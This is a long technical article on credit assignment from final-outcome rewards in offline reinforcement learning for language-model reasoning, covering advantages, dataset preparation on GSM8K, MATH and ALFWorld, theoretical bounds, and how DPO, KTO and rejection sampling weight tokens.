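# Credit assignment from final-outcome rewards in offline reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning

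## One final score for many reasoning steps

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a score, and training makes the actions that preceded high scores more likely. Developers now use it to improve large language models at problems that take many steps, such as mathematics, programming or operating a website. The easiest way to score an attempt at these problems is to check the end result. A program compares the final answer with the known one and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. This number, called the outcome reward, is a single score for everything the model wrote to reach its answer.

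Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each part of a solution contributed to the outcome reward. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, and it takes a particular form in offline reinforcement learning, where the model must learn from a fixed collection of solutions, each scored once, without producing new ones.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, gives typical lengths for three kinds of output that each receive a single yes-or-no score. A solution to a grade-school problem takes about 500 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. Agents that use tools routinely exceed 100,000 tokens over ten to a hundred or more exchanges with their environment.

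### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it to the text, and repeats. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a Markov decision process, the standard framework for reinforcement learning, in which an agent in some state picks an action and moves to a new state. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The transition appends that token to the state, so the same token in the same state always leads to the same next state, and only the choice of token is random.

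*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) assigns a reward of zero to every token before the end-of-sequence marker. When the model emits that marker, the whole response receives its score and the process ends.

A trajectory is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer. A step is one unit of reasoning within a trajectory, usually a line or a sentence, so it contains many tokens.

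Unlike most reinforcement-learning problems, language-model reasoning lets a researcher return to an earlier state. The state is only text, so the researcher can give the model a half-finished solution and have the model continue it many times. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) bases its training method on this property.

The definition of a state changes slightly for tasks with an external environment. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024) define the next state as the previous text plus the model's command (say, "go to desk 1") and the resulting observation. Each command and its observation form one turn. The text now records only what the agent has observed, so feeding it back to the model does not restore the environment to its earlier state.

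### What training maximises

The model in training is the policy, written π: a rule that gives a probability to each action in each state. It usually starts as a model that has already learned from worked solutions by ordinary supervised training. A frozen copy of that starting point serves as the reference policy, π_ref. Kazemnejad and colleagues write the usual objective as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right]$$

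where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ a response that the policy samples. The first term is the average outcome reward, which with scores of 0 and 1 is just the fraction of problems solved. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the reference. The number β sets the price of drifting. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective would preserve the starting model's general competence, since the reward depends on the final answer alone.

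The penalty is the sum over tokens of β times the logarithm of π/π_ref. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gave it 0.25, the logarithm is about 0.69. At β = 0.03, the setting Wang and colleagues used, that token adds about 0.02 to the penalty, so roughly fifty such tokens would cancel the entire reward for a right answer. Tokens that the policy has made less likely reduce the penalty slightly, but the total is never negative when averaged over text the policy generates.

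### Value and advantage

The value of a state, V(s), is the expected outcome reward if the policy continues from there. When the scores are 0 and 1, this is the probability that the partial solution will end in the right answer. Value therefore depends on which model continues, since a strong model can correctly finish some partial solutions that a weak one would get wrong. When the objective includes the penalty above, researchers often use a "soft" value, which also subtracts the penalties still to come. A model that estimates either quantity is called a value function, or critic.

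The advantage of an action is the change in value that it brings:

$$A(s_t, a_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) + r(s_t, a_t)$$

Each token leads to only one possible next state, so this formula doesn't need the average over next states that most of reinforcement learning would require. Since the reward r is zero except at the end, the advantage of nearly every token is the value after it minus the value before it. The same subtraction gives the advantage of a whole step.

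Partial solutions carry information about whether the final answer will be correct. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained one model to predict, after every token, whether a solution would reach the right answer, and they likened it to a value function. They trained a second model to judge only complete solutions. The token-by-token model learned more slowly at first but eventually became better than the second model at identifying correct solutions.

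The advantage matters because it is the weight in the training update. In policy-gradient methods, the most common family, each update moves the model's parameters along

$$\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A(s_t, a_t)$$

where θ stands for the parameters. A positive advantage raises the probability of that token in that context, and a negative one lowers it. But nobody knows the true advantages. Credit assignment, in practice, comes down to what number to put in their place.

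### A four-step example

In an example with invented figures, a model solves a word problem half the time, but one of its four-step attempts fails. Step 1 copies out the given quantities, which leaves the chance of success at 0.5. Step 2 sets up the right calculation, which raises the chance to 0.9. Step 3 contains an arithmetic error, which lowers it to 0.1 rather than zero because the model sometimes corrects its own mistakes. Step 4 gives the wrong total.

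The simplest rule, uniform credit, gives every token of a trajectory the same weight, derived from the outcome. A common version sets this weight to the attempt's score minus the model's average score on the problem, which here gives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1, does this by sampling several answers to a problem, subtracting their average score from each answer's score, and rescaling the results.

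| Step | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Uniform credit | Value difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copies the quantities | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2. Finds the method | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| 3. Slips in the arithmetic | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| 4. Reports the wrong total | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The value differences for this attempt add up to −0.5 whatever the intermediate chances are, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, leaving the final score minus the starting chance. The differences therefore divide a fixed total among the steps according to how each one changed the chance of success. Uniform credit instead assigns the full −0.5 to every step, so it pushes down the tokens of step 2, the best step in the solution, as hard as those of step 3, which contains the error. Dividing the −0.5 by four would not help, because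 step 2 would still get negative credit when it deserves positive credit.

Given enough samples, however, uniform credit is noisy but correct on average, which probably explains much of its success. Suppose many solutions share the same second step. If nine in ten succeed and receive +0.5, and one in ten fails and receives −0.5, the step's average credit is +0.4, which matches the value difference in the table. Zhang calls uniform credit a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter trajectories. Averaging is less reliable with a fixed dataset. Wang and colleagues sampled ten solutions per problem for their smaller mathematics model, so a particular second step, word for word, may occur in only one of them. If that solution fails, only the model's generalisation from similar solutions can correct the −0.5.

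Real solutions look at least as lopsided as the invented one. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the chance of success before and after each step on a set of competition problems and found that most steps barely changed it. In one solution they print, a single step accounted for the whole improvement, and after it the model always reached the right answer. Wang and colleagues show a harmful step. Partway through a problem, one candidate next line wrongly gives a girl named Betty a total of 50 + 30 = 80 dollars. Their trained value function drops from 0.816 to 0.385 across that line, an advantage of −0.431. This is a learned estimate from one hand-picked example, so it illustrates a working critic but doesn't establish how often critics work.

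Like the outcome reward they are based on, value differences can credit unsound steps. Cobbe and colleagues warn that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. For example, a solution with two errors that cancel out still earns a reward of 1. Even a perfect value function would credit any step that makes the right final answer more likely, whether or not the step is sound.

### Fixed data and fresh samples

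According to the standard tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a policy in online reinforcement learning learns from data it gathers during training, while in offline reinforcement learning it learns from a fixed dataset, collected once by a policy that may be unknown. For language models, such a dataset typically consists of trajectories labeled with reward, value or advantage, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). The simplest offline methods are rejection sampling, which is supervised training on only the successful trajectories, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred trajectory relative to a dispreferred one.

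The distinction between online and offline training is less clear in practice than in the tutorial. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) points out that much "online" training isn't strictly online, because the training software computes different probabilities for a text than the ones used to generate it. The policy therefore learns from data that a slightly different policy generated.

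The most obvious reason to work offline is to save computing resources. An online run has to keep generating long answers during training. *RoiRL* (2025) describes one online method that fills up the graphics processors because it holds a reference model in memory, samples repeatedly, and calculates every answer's probability under both the reference model and the model being trained. The same paper describes online training as very sensitive to its settings. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) argues more fully for fixed data. It argues that machines that only generate text can run at full speed because they don't pause to receive updated weights, and that training is steadier because a bad update can't produce bad data that leads to a worse update. A team can also reuse the same stored answers to try a dozen loss functions or learning rates, whereas online training would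 have to generate new answers for each. Lu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way, from eight stored answers per question. However, they report no online run from the same starting model, so they argue for the stability and savings without measuring them.

Outside mathematics, researchers may train offline because fresh experience is expensive or dangerous to collect. Levine and colleagues give robotics and healthcare as examples.

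Lu and colleagues also concede two drawbacks of learning from a fixed set of examples. The policy is generally limited by the best examples in the set, and as it changes, the stored trajectories look less and less like what it would now write. Lu and colleagues expect this mismatch to stay small when the starting model is already good. Levine and colleagues are more worried about it in general, and warn that many methods that can learn from another policy's data often fail when they have no other data. The mismatch also affects credit assignment, because a step's value depends on which policy finishes the solution, so a value estimated for the old policy can be out of date for the new one.

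### GSM8K, MATH and ALFWorld

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from three public benchmarks. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021, contains about 8,800 grade-school word problems, 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The solver has to work out that she baked 96 cookies and that each person eats 6. Every problem comes with a written solution, but a program scores only the final number.

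The known answers are occasionally wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2 percent of the problems contain serious errors, and one of the three examples in their paper seems to be among them. Guests at a party drink 9, 8 and 5 of 36 sodas, which leaves 14. The printed solution adds a stray 3 to the number drunk and gives 11, so a model that reasoned correctly would receive a 0.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a harder set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, across seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. In one of the easier problems, the task is to find how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones. The answer is seven. The model writes its final answer inside a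 special box command, and a program checks the contents against the known answer, treating 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. The best language model tested in the paper scored 6.9 percent, while a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 of a sample of 20 problems.

Both sets are now easy for leading models. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports that a model passed 90 percent on GSM8K about three years after the benchmark's release, and that OpenAI's o1 solved MATH almost perfectly in December 2024. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the makers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report a score on MATH-500, a widely used subset of 500 MATH problems. Both sets remain useful for comparing training methods on small models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in Wang and colleagues'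 experiments scored 73.5 percent on GSM8K and 47.5 percent on MATH before any reinforcement learning, which leaves plenty of room for one method to beat another.

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) tests action rather than calculation by turning simulated household chores into text games of six types. Most types require the agent to find an object, sometimes heat, cool or clean it, and put it somewhere. There are 3,553 training tasks, 140 test tasks in rooms that also appear in training, and 134 test tasks in rooms that don't. In *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026), the language model reads a description of the room, an instruction such as to put a pillow in the armchair, and a list of ten permitted actions, including "go to", "take" and "open". If a command fails, the only reply is that nothing happens.

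Shridhar and colleagues also report a partial score, which gives a third of the marks for putting a cold potato on the countertop when the task asks for a hot one. Wang and colleagues score more strictly, giving 1 for finishing the task within 40 turns and 0 otherwise. Shridhar and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with such sparse scores in 2020, but their agent made no meaningful progress. It had to generate commands token by token, and they estimated the odds of producing a valid ten-token command by chance at about 7 in 10⁴⁴. A policy that starts from a pretrained language model and example trajectories can write valid commands from the beginning, so some attempts succeed and provide an outcome reward to distribute among their steps.

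## Preparing a fixed set of scored solutions

Before offline training starts, a team runs the starting model several times on every training problem, checks each final answer, and stores the attempts with their scores. The team's choices at this stage limit all later credit assignment, because training can only compare steps that appear in the stored solutions.

### How many solutions to sample

Published methods use between 8 and 20 solutions per problem. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used 8, a common group size in online training. For Offline REasoning Optimization (OREO), Wang and colleagues sampled 10 for their 1.5-billion-parameter model and 16 for their 7-billion-parameter model. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (Ji, Liu and colleagues,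 2024) used 20 for each of the 7,500 MATH training problems, for a total of 150,000 trajectories.

Sampling more attempts per problem mainly raises the chance of getting both right and wrong answers to the same problem. If a model solves a problem 5 percent of the time, eight independent attempts all fail with probability 0.66, and twenty with probability 0.36. If it solves a problem 90 percent of the time, eight attempts all succeed with probability 0.43, and twenty with probability 0.12. For a problem the model solves half the time, eight attempts almost always include both right and wrong answers. The extra attempts therefore help most on very hard and very easy problems, but using the same number for every problem means generating them for all problems. The published results don't show which number is best, because the models and training losses also differ.

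It also matters which model writes the solutions. Oh and colleagues usually trained their model on its own solutions, but also tried a public set of preference data that it had not written. All three methods they tested on the public set did worse on average than on the model's own solutions. The researchers suggest this may be partly because the data came from outside the model. But the public set also labels single steps instead of whole solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

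### What each method keeps

Suppose 20 attempts at a problem give 1 right answer and 19 wrong ones. Rejection sampling keeps the right one and throws away the rest. DPO needs pairs of right and wrong solutions, so every pair must reuse the single right one. Wang and colleagues allowed at most 6 pairs per problem when training their smaller model with DPO, so at least 13 of the wrong solutions would go unused. Unpaired methods, including OREO and Direct Q-function Optimization (DQO) by Ji and colleagues, take solutions one at a time and can use all 20.

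For their 7-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues cut the 16 samples to at most 4 correct and 4 incorrect solutions. They kept no more correct solutions than incorrect ones, except that they always kept at least one correct solution if there was one. The table applies this rule and the three simpler ones to 20 attempts.

| Right / wrong | Rejection sampling | Possible pairs | Four-and-four rule | Unpaired, no cap |
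|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 19 | 1 | 19, all with the same right solution | 1 right, 4 wrong | 20 |
| 10 / 10 | 10 | 100 | 4 right, 4 wrong | 20 |
| 19 / 1 | 19 | 19, all with the same wrong solution | 1 right, 1 wrong | 20 |
| 20 / 0 | 20 | 0 | 1 right | 20 |
| 0 / 20 | 0 | 0 | 4 wrong | 20 |

Ji and colleagues found that most problems gave highly unbalanced results, especially when the model was weak at the task. From 150,000 attempts at MATH, rejection sampling kept 94,117 for Qwen2-7B but only 28,295 for the weaker Gemma 7B. Rejection sampling therefore discards the most attempts on the problems where the model has the most to learn.

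Balancing keeps right answers to easy problems from dominating the data, but it also removes information about how often the model succeeds. If 14 of 16 attempts are right, the four-and-four rule keeps 2 right and 2 wrong. A value function fitted to those four would learn a starting value near 0.5, although the model's true success rate is closer to 0.9.

Wrong solutions are useful only alongside right ones. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) tested this with a method that combines stored solutions with fresh ones. Each problem had three stored solutions, of which zero to three were wrong. Wrong solutions helped as a contrast to right ones, but scores fell when all three were wrong.

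### When every attempt has the same score

If all attempts at a problem fail, or all succeed, subtracting their average score leaves zero for each, so methods that use this baseline learn nothing from the problem. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) describes how training stalls for this reason on problems that a model almost never solves in 512 attempts. Its remedy is to keep sampling until one correct solution appears, then store it.

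Oh et al. and Lu et al. both discard problems whose stored solutions are all wrong. They score answers +1 or −1 without subtracting an average, so training on such a problem would lower the probability of every stored solution. Lu et al. began with eight answers to each of 6,068 hard questions, or 48,544 in all, and ended with 14,512 right answers and 15,703 wrong ones.

Part of that loss came from a second filter, which removed right answers longer than 48,000 tokens so that the model wouldn't learn to favour long answers. The filter kept wrong answers of that length, so every remaining answer over 48,000 tokens was wrong. The trained model's average response on the 2025 AIME still grew from about 26,000 tokens to about 40,000.

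If every sampled solution to a problem is wrong, a method with a value function can still learn that the model is unlikely to solve that problem. But since all the solutions score 0, the outcomes provide no basis for preferring one step to another.

### Marking where a step ends

Methods that credit whole steps need a rule for where each step ends. Wang and colleagues split GSM8K solutions at line breaks, because the dataset already puts each step on its own line. They split MATH solutions at both line breaks and full stops. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) marks the last token of each step, such as the line break, and trains a model to predict a score there. In agent tasks, each turn is a natural unit.

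If a step is too long, good and bad reasoning receive the same credit. In the four-step example above, finding the method received +0.4 and the arithmetic slip −0.8. If both had been in one step, that step would have received −0.4, and training would have discouraged the right method along with the slip.

Ji and colleagues give a real example in which they split a solution at blank lines. The problem says that Jorge and Matias have equal numbers of baseball cards, 6 fewer than Carlos, who has 20. The model uses x for Jorge's and Matias's equal number and y for Carlos's, then writes three equations in one block: x = y, y = x + 6 and y = 20. Only the first is wrong. The learned value falls from 0.668 to 0.102 across the block, so a method that assigns credit by block would penalize all three equations equally.

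Cutting a solution too finely adds noise, because each step's credit is the difference between two imperfect estimates. A rule that treats every full stop as a boundary would split 3.14 in two, and the blank-line rule made the heading "Step 3: Substitute the equations to find x" a separate step. Such fragments should get a credit of about zero, but errors in the estimates can shift it. OREO's standard version works token by token, so it doesn't require choosing step boundaries.

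### Right answers with wrong steps

A false positive is a solution that reaches the right answer, and so earns the full reward, despite at least one wrong step.

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a separate language model, Qwen3-32B, to check the reasoning in three models' correct-answer solutions to a set of mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B found flawed reasoning in 20 to 40 percent of these solutions. The share depends on which model does the checking, and the paper found that many others flag trivial faults, such as unsimplified fractions.

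A newer study, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), relies partly on human experts. It covers 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to very hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (about 16 percent) contained a false step, whether or not the answer depended on it. Even experts find such errors hard to identify. The physicists' labels agreed with a separate set from AI models 79 percent of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both sets marked a wrong step, it was the same step only about half the time.

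The rate can be much higher on problems chosen because they produced false positives. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested stronger models on 32 questions where all of a baseline model's right answers had been false positives. The false-positive rate was 4 in 29 for GPT-5 and 12 in 25 for o4-mini. These results show that strong models make such errors too, but they don't estimate the usual rate because of how the questions were chosen.

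Ding and colleagues grouped problems by how often a model solved them and found that false positives, solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, made up the largest share of right answers on the problems it rarely solved. When only one of 20 attempts reaches the right answer, that solution is therefore the one that most needs checking, and pairing it with every wrong attempt uses it 19 times.

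One remedy is to have a strong model read the solutions with correct final answers and remove those with flawed reasoning. Ding and colleagues considered a large judge too slow for online training, so they trained a smaller one. Speed matters less with a fixed dataset, because the judge needs to read each solution only once. But an overly strict judge will also remove sound solutions, and hard problems may have few of them.

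Wrong answer keys, which also occur in GSM8K, cause the opposite error. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the physics questions and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

### Choices missing from the data

Stored solutions can show how good a choice is only if some of them include it. If every stored solution to a geometry problem uses coordinates, the scores may show which coordinate calculations go wrong, but they give no direct evidence about a proof by similar triangles. A network may estimate the value of that proof from other problems, but the data for this problem can't correct a bad estimate.

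Researchers measure coverage by how much more often the new policy does something than the old policy that collected the data. Suppose a solution involves ten two-way choices, and the old policy takes each branch half the time. If the new policy takes the better branch 90 percent of the time, each good choice becomes 1.8 times as likely. Making all ten good choices becomes 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, times as likely, so the old data may contain hardly any examples of what the new policy often does.

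Which of these ratios matters depends on how much of the history a state includes. In a maze, different routes can lead to the same square, so an algorithm can pool data from all of them to judge the next move. In text, the state is everything written so far, so two solutions that differ in one early word never share a state after that word.

### Outcome labels compared with step labels

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked how much a learner loses by seeing one total score instead of a score for every step. In their model, each of H steps earns a hidden reward, and the outcome is the sum of these rewards, a number between 0 and 1. The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

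- The trajectories are independent samples from a single policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$.
- The learner chooses from a set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible reward functions that includes the true one.
- The data cover the policies of interest, so that the following ratio is not too large:

$$C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{off}}) = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{P_h(s,a;\pi)}{P_h(s,a;\pi_{\mathrm{off}})}$$

Here $P_h(s,a;\pi)$ is the probability that policy π is in state s at step h and takes action a there.

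The procedure has two stages. With half the data, the learner finds the reward function whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded outcomes, by least squares. It then uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half, and passes the result to any offline method that expects them. Jia and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted rewards misjudge the expected score J of any policy by at most about

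$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where n is the number of trajectories and a constant factor is left out. The error grows with the number of steps, but only as a power of H. Before this result, the usual analysis relied on the ratio for whole trajectories, which can grow exponentially.

The proof is difficult because errors can cancel. The fitted rewards might be 0.3 too high at step 2 and 0.3 too low at step 5, and still give the right total. A new policy that took the first of these steps but not the second would get a wrong score. But if many trajectories pass through the same state, with varied beginnings and endings, the errors before that state can't keep cancelling the errors after it. So if the totals fit the data, the errors on each side of a well-visited state must be nearly constant across trajectories. The coverage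 ratio limits how often the new policy can reach poorly visited states.

This argument depends on different paths meeting, which doesn't happen in text generation. When Jia and colleagues apply their analysis to DPO, they acknowledge that their ratio essentially becomes the whole-trajectory ratio for language models working token by token. In the ten-choice example, the ratio is then 357 instead of 1.8. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that the dependence on whole-sequence coverage is sometimes unavoidable for algorithms that can sample from a reference model and check outcomes but have no value function. In the worst case, the number of checks they need grows in proportion to the whole-trajectory ratio.

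In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) prove that when the outcome is a sum of step rewards, learning from outcome labels is harder than learning from step labels by a factor of H, which no algorithm can avoid in general. If a trajectory succeeds only when every step does, a learner may need on the order of 2^H trajectories, even with good coverage. Mathematics solutions often resemble this case because one mistake can spoil the answer, although models sometimes notice and correct their mistakes. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds another exponential gap in an online setting, for certain reward functions.

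Finite data weaken the guarantee further. Sampling ten solutions for each GSM8K and MATH training problem gives n = 149,730 trajectories. If each token counts as a step and a solution has 500 tokens, H^{3/2} divided by the square root of n is about 29, before accounting for coverage or the size of $\mathcal{R}$. The error can't exceed 1, so a bound of 29 guarantees nothing, though training may still work well. With eight steps per solution, this figure falls to 0.06, but the other factors can still make the bound useless.

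The assumptions also fit large networks poorly, because these networks can represent an enormous set of functions and gradient descent may not find the best fit among them. Discarding problems whose solutions are all wrong, or balancing right and wrong answers, means that the trajectories are no longer independent samples from one policy.

The theorem also compares outcomes only with step rewards that sum to them. If the only reward comes at the end, those step rewards are zeros followed by the outcome, so the two kinds of label contain the same information. An expert's note that step 3 is unsound, in a solution that still reaches the right answer, adds information that is missing from the outcome. Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of step labels probably comes from limitations of current algorithms. Their proof supports that view for problems where different paths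 can lead to the same state and rewards add up, but doesn't establish it for text written one token at a time.

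## Training with equal credit for every token, and how it fails

Giving every token equal credit takes the least computation of any way to train on scored solutions, because it doesn't require estimating which steps mattered. It needs no critic and no further sampling, so a finer credit scheme is worth using only if it gives better results.

### Four losses and their weights

Each of the four methods below updates the model using a weighted sum of the gradients of the tokens' log-probabilities, and the methods differ in the weights. In what follows, $y_w$ is a correct solution to prompt $x$, $y_l$ is an incorrect one, and $n$ is the number of tokens in a solution.

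Rejection sampling discards wrong solutions and trains on each correct solution $y_w$ with the loss $-\log \pi(y_w|x)$. Every token therefore has weight 1 in a correct solution and weight 0 in a wrong one.

DPO takes a right and a wrong solution to the same problem and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

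where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity in brackets is the margin: how much more the policy has raised the right solution than the wrong one, relative to the reference. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, write out the gradient, and it gives every token of the right solution the weight +βc and every token of the wrong one −βc, with c = σ(−margin). At the start the margin is zero and c is 0.5. Once the margin reaches 2, c has dropped to 0.12, so DPO eases off on pairs that it already separates well.

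Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses a loss based on a psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses, and it doesn't need paired solutions. It compares each solution's log-ratio, $\log \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with $z_0$, the average log-ratio over the dataset. With the default settings, the loss for a right solution is 1 − σ(β(log-ratio − $z_0$)), and for a wrong solution the sign inside σ flips. A solution's weight in the gradient is largest, at β/4, when its log-ratio equals the average, and shrinks as the log-ratio moves away in either direction.

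The offline policy gradient also takes solutions singly. Oh and colleagues write its objective as the average of

$$R \cdot \pi(y|x)^{1/n}, \qquad R = +1 \text{ or } -1$$

The second factor is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, p̄. Differentiating gives each token the weight R·p̄/n. For a correct 500-token solution with p̄ = 0.9, the weight is 0.0018 per token. Dividing by n stops long solutions from dominating the update.

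| Method | Token of a right solution | Token of a wrong solution | Needs pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 1 | 0 | No |
| DPO | +βc | −βc | Yes |
| KTO | up to +β/4 | down to −β/4 | No |
| Offline policy gradient | +p̄/n | −p̄/n | No |

It is hard to say which of these methods works best, because two studies ranked rejection sampling and DPO differently. On their 1.5-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues found that rejection sampling raised MATH accuracy from 47.5 to 50.3 percent, DPO to 49.2 and KTO to 48.3. On GSM8K, KTO ended slightly below the starting model. Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH problems and averaged its accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks. Rejection sampling raised the average from 38.75 to 40.79, and DPO raised it to 47.85.

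Learning-rate tuning may explain part of the disagreement. In the same experiments, DPO scored 47.85 with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. At 1 × 10⁻⁶ it scored 39.18, barely above the untrained model, and at 1 × 10⁻⁵ it scored 34.63, below the untrained model. A paper that reports DPO as weak may have used a learning rate outside the narrow range where it works well.

### DPO's equation for whole solutions

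DPO looks like a method with no notion of steps at all, but one can derive it from a condition on single tokens. When a policy π* is the best possible under the penalised objective from the first section, every token satisfies

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t|s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

where V* is the soft value under π*. The right-hand side is the advantage. So at the optimum, the policy has raised or lowered each token's log-probability in exact proportion to that token's advantage.

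Rafailov and colleagues add this condition up over all the tokens of a solution. The intermediate values cancel, as they did in the four-step example, and the value after the last token is zero. What remains is

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} = R(x,y) - V^*(s_0)$$

Here R(x,y) is the outcome reward and $s_0$ is the prompt. The starting value V*($s_0$) is unknown, but it is the same for two solutions to the same problem, so subtracting the equation for the wrong solution from the equation for the right one cancels it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the first solution beats the second is σ of the difference in their rewards. Replacing the rewards with the log-ratios and maximising the probability of the observed preferences gives the DPO loss.

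The first equation has one condition for every token. Summing over the tokens leaves only the second equation, a single condition on the whole solution, so any way of spreading the same total over the tokens satisfies it.

The Bradley–Terry step also fits checked answers badly. Rewards of 1 and 0 should make the right solution win with probability σ(1), about 73 percent, but in a dataset built from an answer checker it always wins. Oh and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry model can reproduce a guaranteed win only with an infinite reward gap, which would drive the probability of the wrong solution to zero whatever the value of β. The loss on this kind of data therefore has no minimum at any finite reward gap, and the penalty meant to keep the policy near its reference becomes much less effective.

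### Does DPO assign credit?

Wang and colleagues list "no credit assignment" among DPO's defects, arguing that DPO relaxes the condition on every token to a condition on the whole trajectory. I think most readers would take this claim about the equation to mean that the per-token information is permanently lost.

 It survives if the data are complete, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose a solution involves choosing method A or B, then calculation C or D. Only A followed by C gives the right answer. The reference policy makes each choice half the time, and β is 0.5. If the trajectory-level equation holds for all four solutions, it determines the probability of each solution, and therefore of each choice. The credit columns show β times the log-ratio of each choice.

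| Solution | Outcome | Optimal probability | Credit for first choice | Credit for second choice | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 1 | 0.71 | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.52 |
| A, D | 0 | 0.10 | +0.24 | −0.72 | −0.48 |
| B, C | 0 | 0.10 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.48 |
| B, D | 0 | 0.10 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.48 |

The equation constrains only the sums, yet the individual credits are correct. Method A gets +0.24 even in the solution that fails, and D gets all the blame for that failure. After B, neither C nor D can improve the outcome, so both get zero.

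If the dataset holds only one pair, A-C preferred to B-D, the subtracted equation requires the two sums to differ by 1, and many policies satisfy it. One leaves the choice of method at fifty-fifty, picks C 88 percent of the time after A, and picks D 12 percent of the time after B. Another picks A 88 percent of the time and leaves the calculation at fifty-fifty. Both solve the problem 44 percent of the time, against 71 percent for the optimum. The first also makes D less likely after B, even though choosing B had already guaranteed failure. How the network generalises from other problems determines which policy training reaches.

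So DPO can assign credit in principle, but finite data limits it because ten or twenty solutions to a problem cover only a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

Rafailov and colleagues argue that generalisation can partly make up for the lack of token-level labels. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. Each label compared two whole summaries, so the model never received a label for an individual word. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the offer from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. When they computed β times the log-ratio for each token, the two errors stood out, and the values for the other tokens barely changed.

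This is a sign of credit assignment, though the researchers call it qualitative. A summary that contradicts the post above it is also easier to detect than a plausible algebra mistake. On a few mathematics examples, Wang and colleagues found that the same kind of reading discriminated less well than a separate value function.

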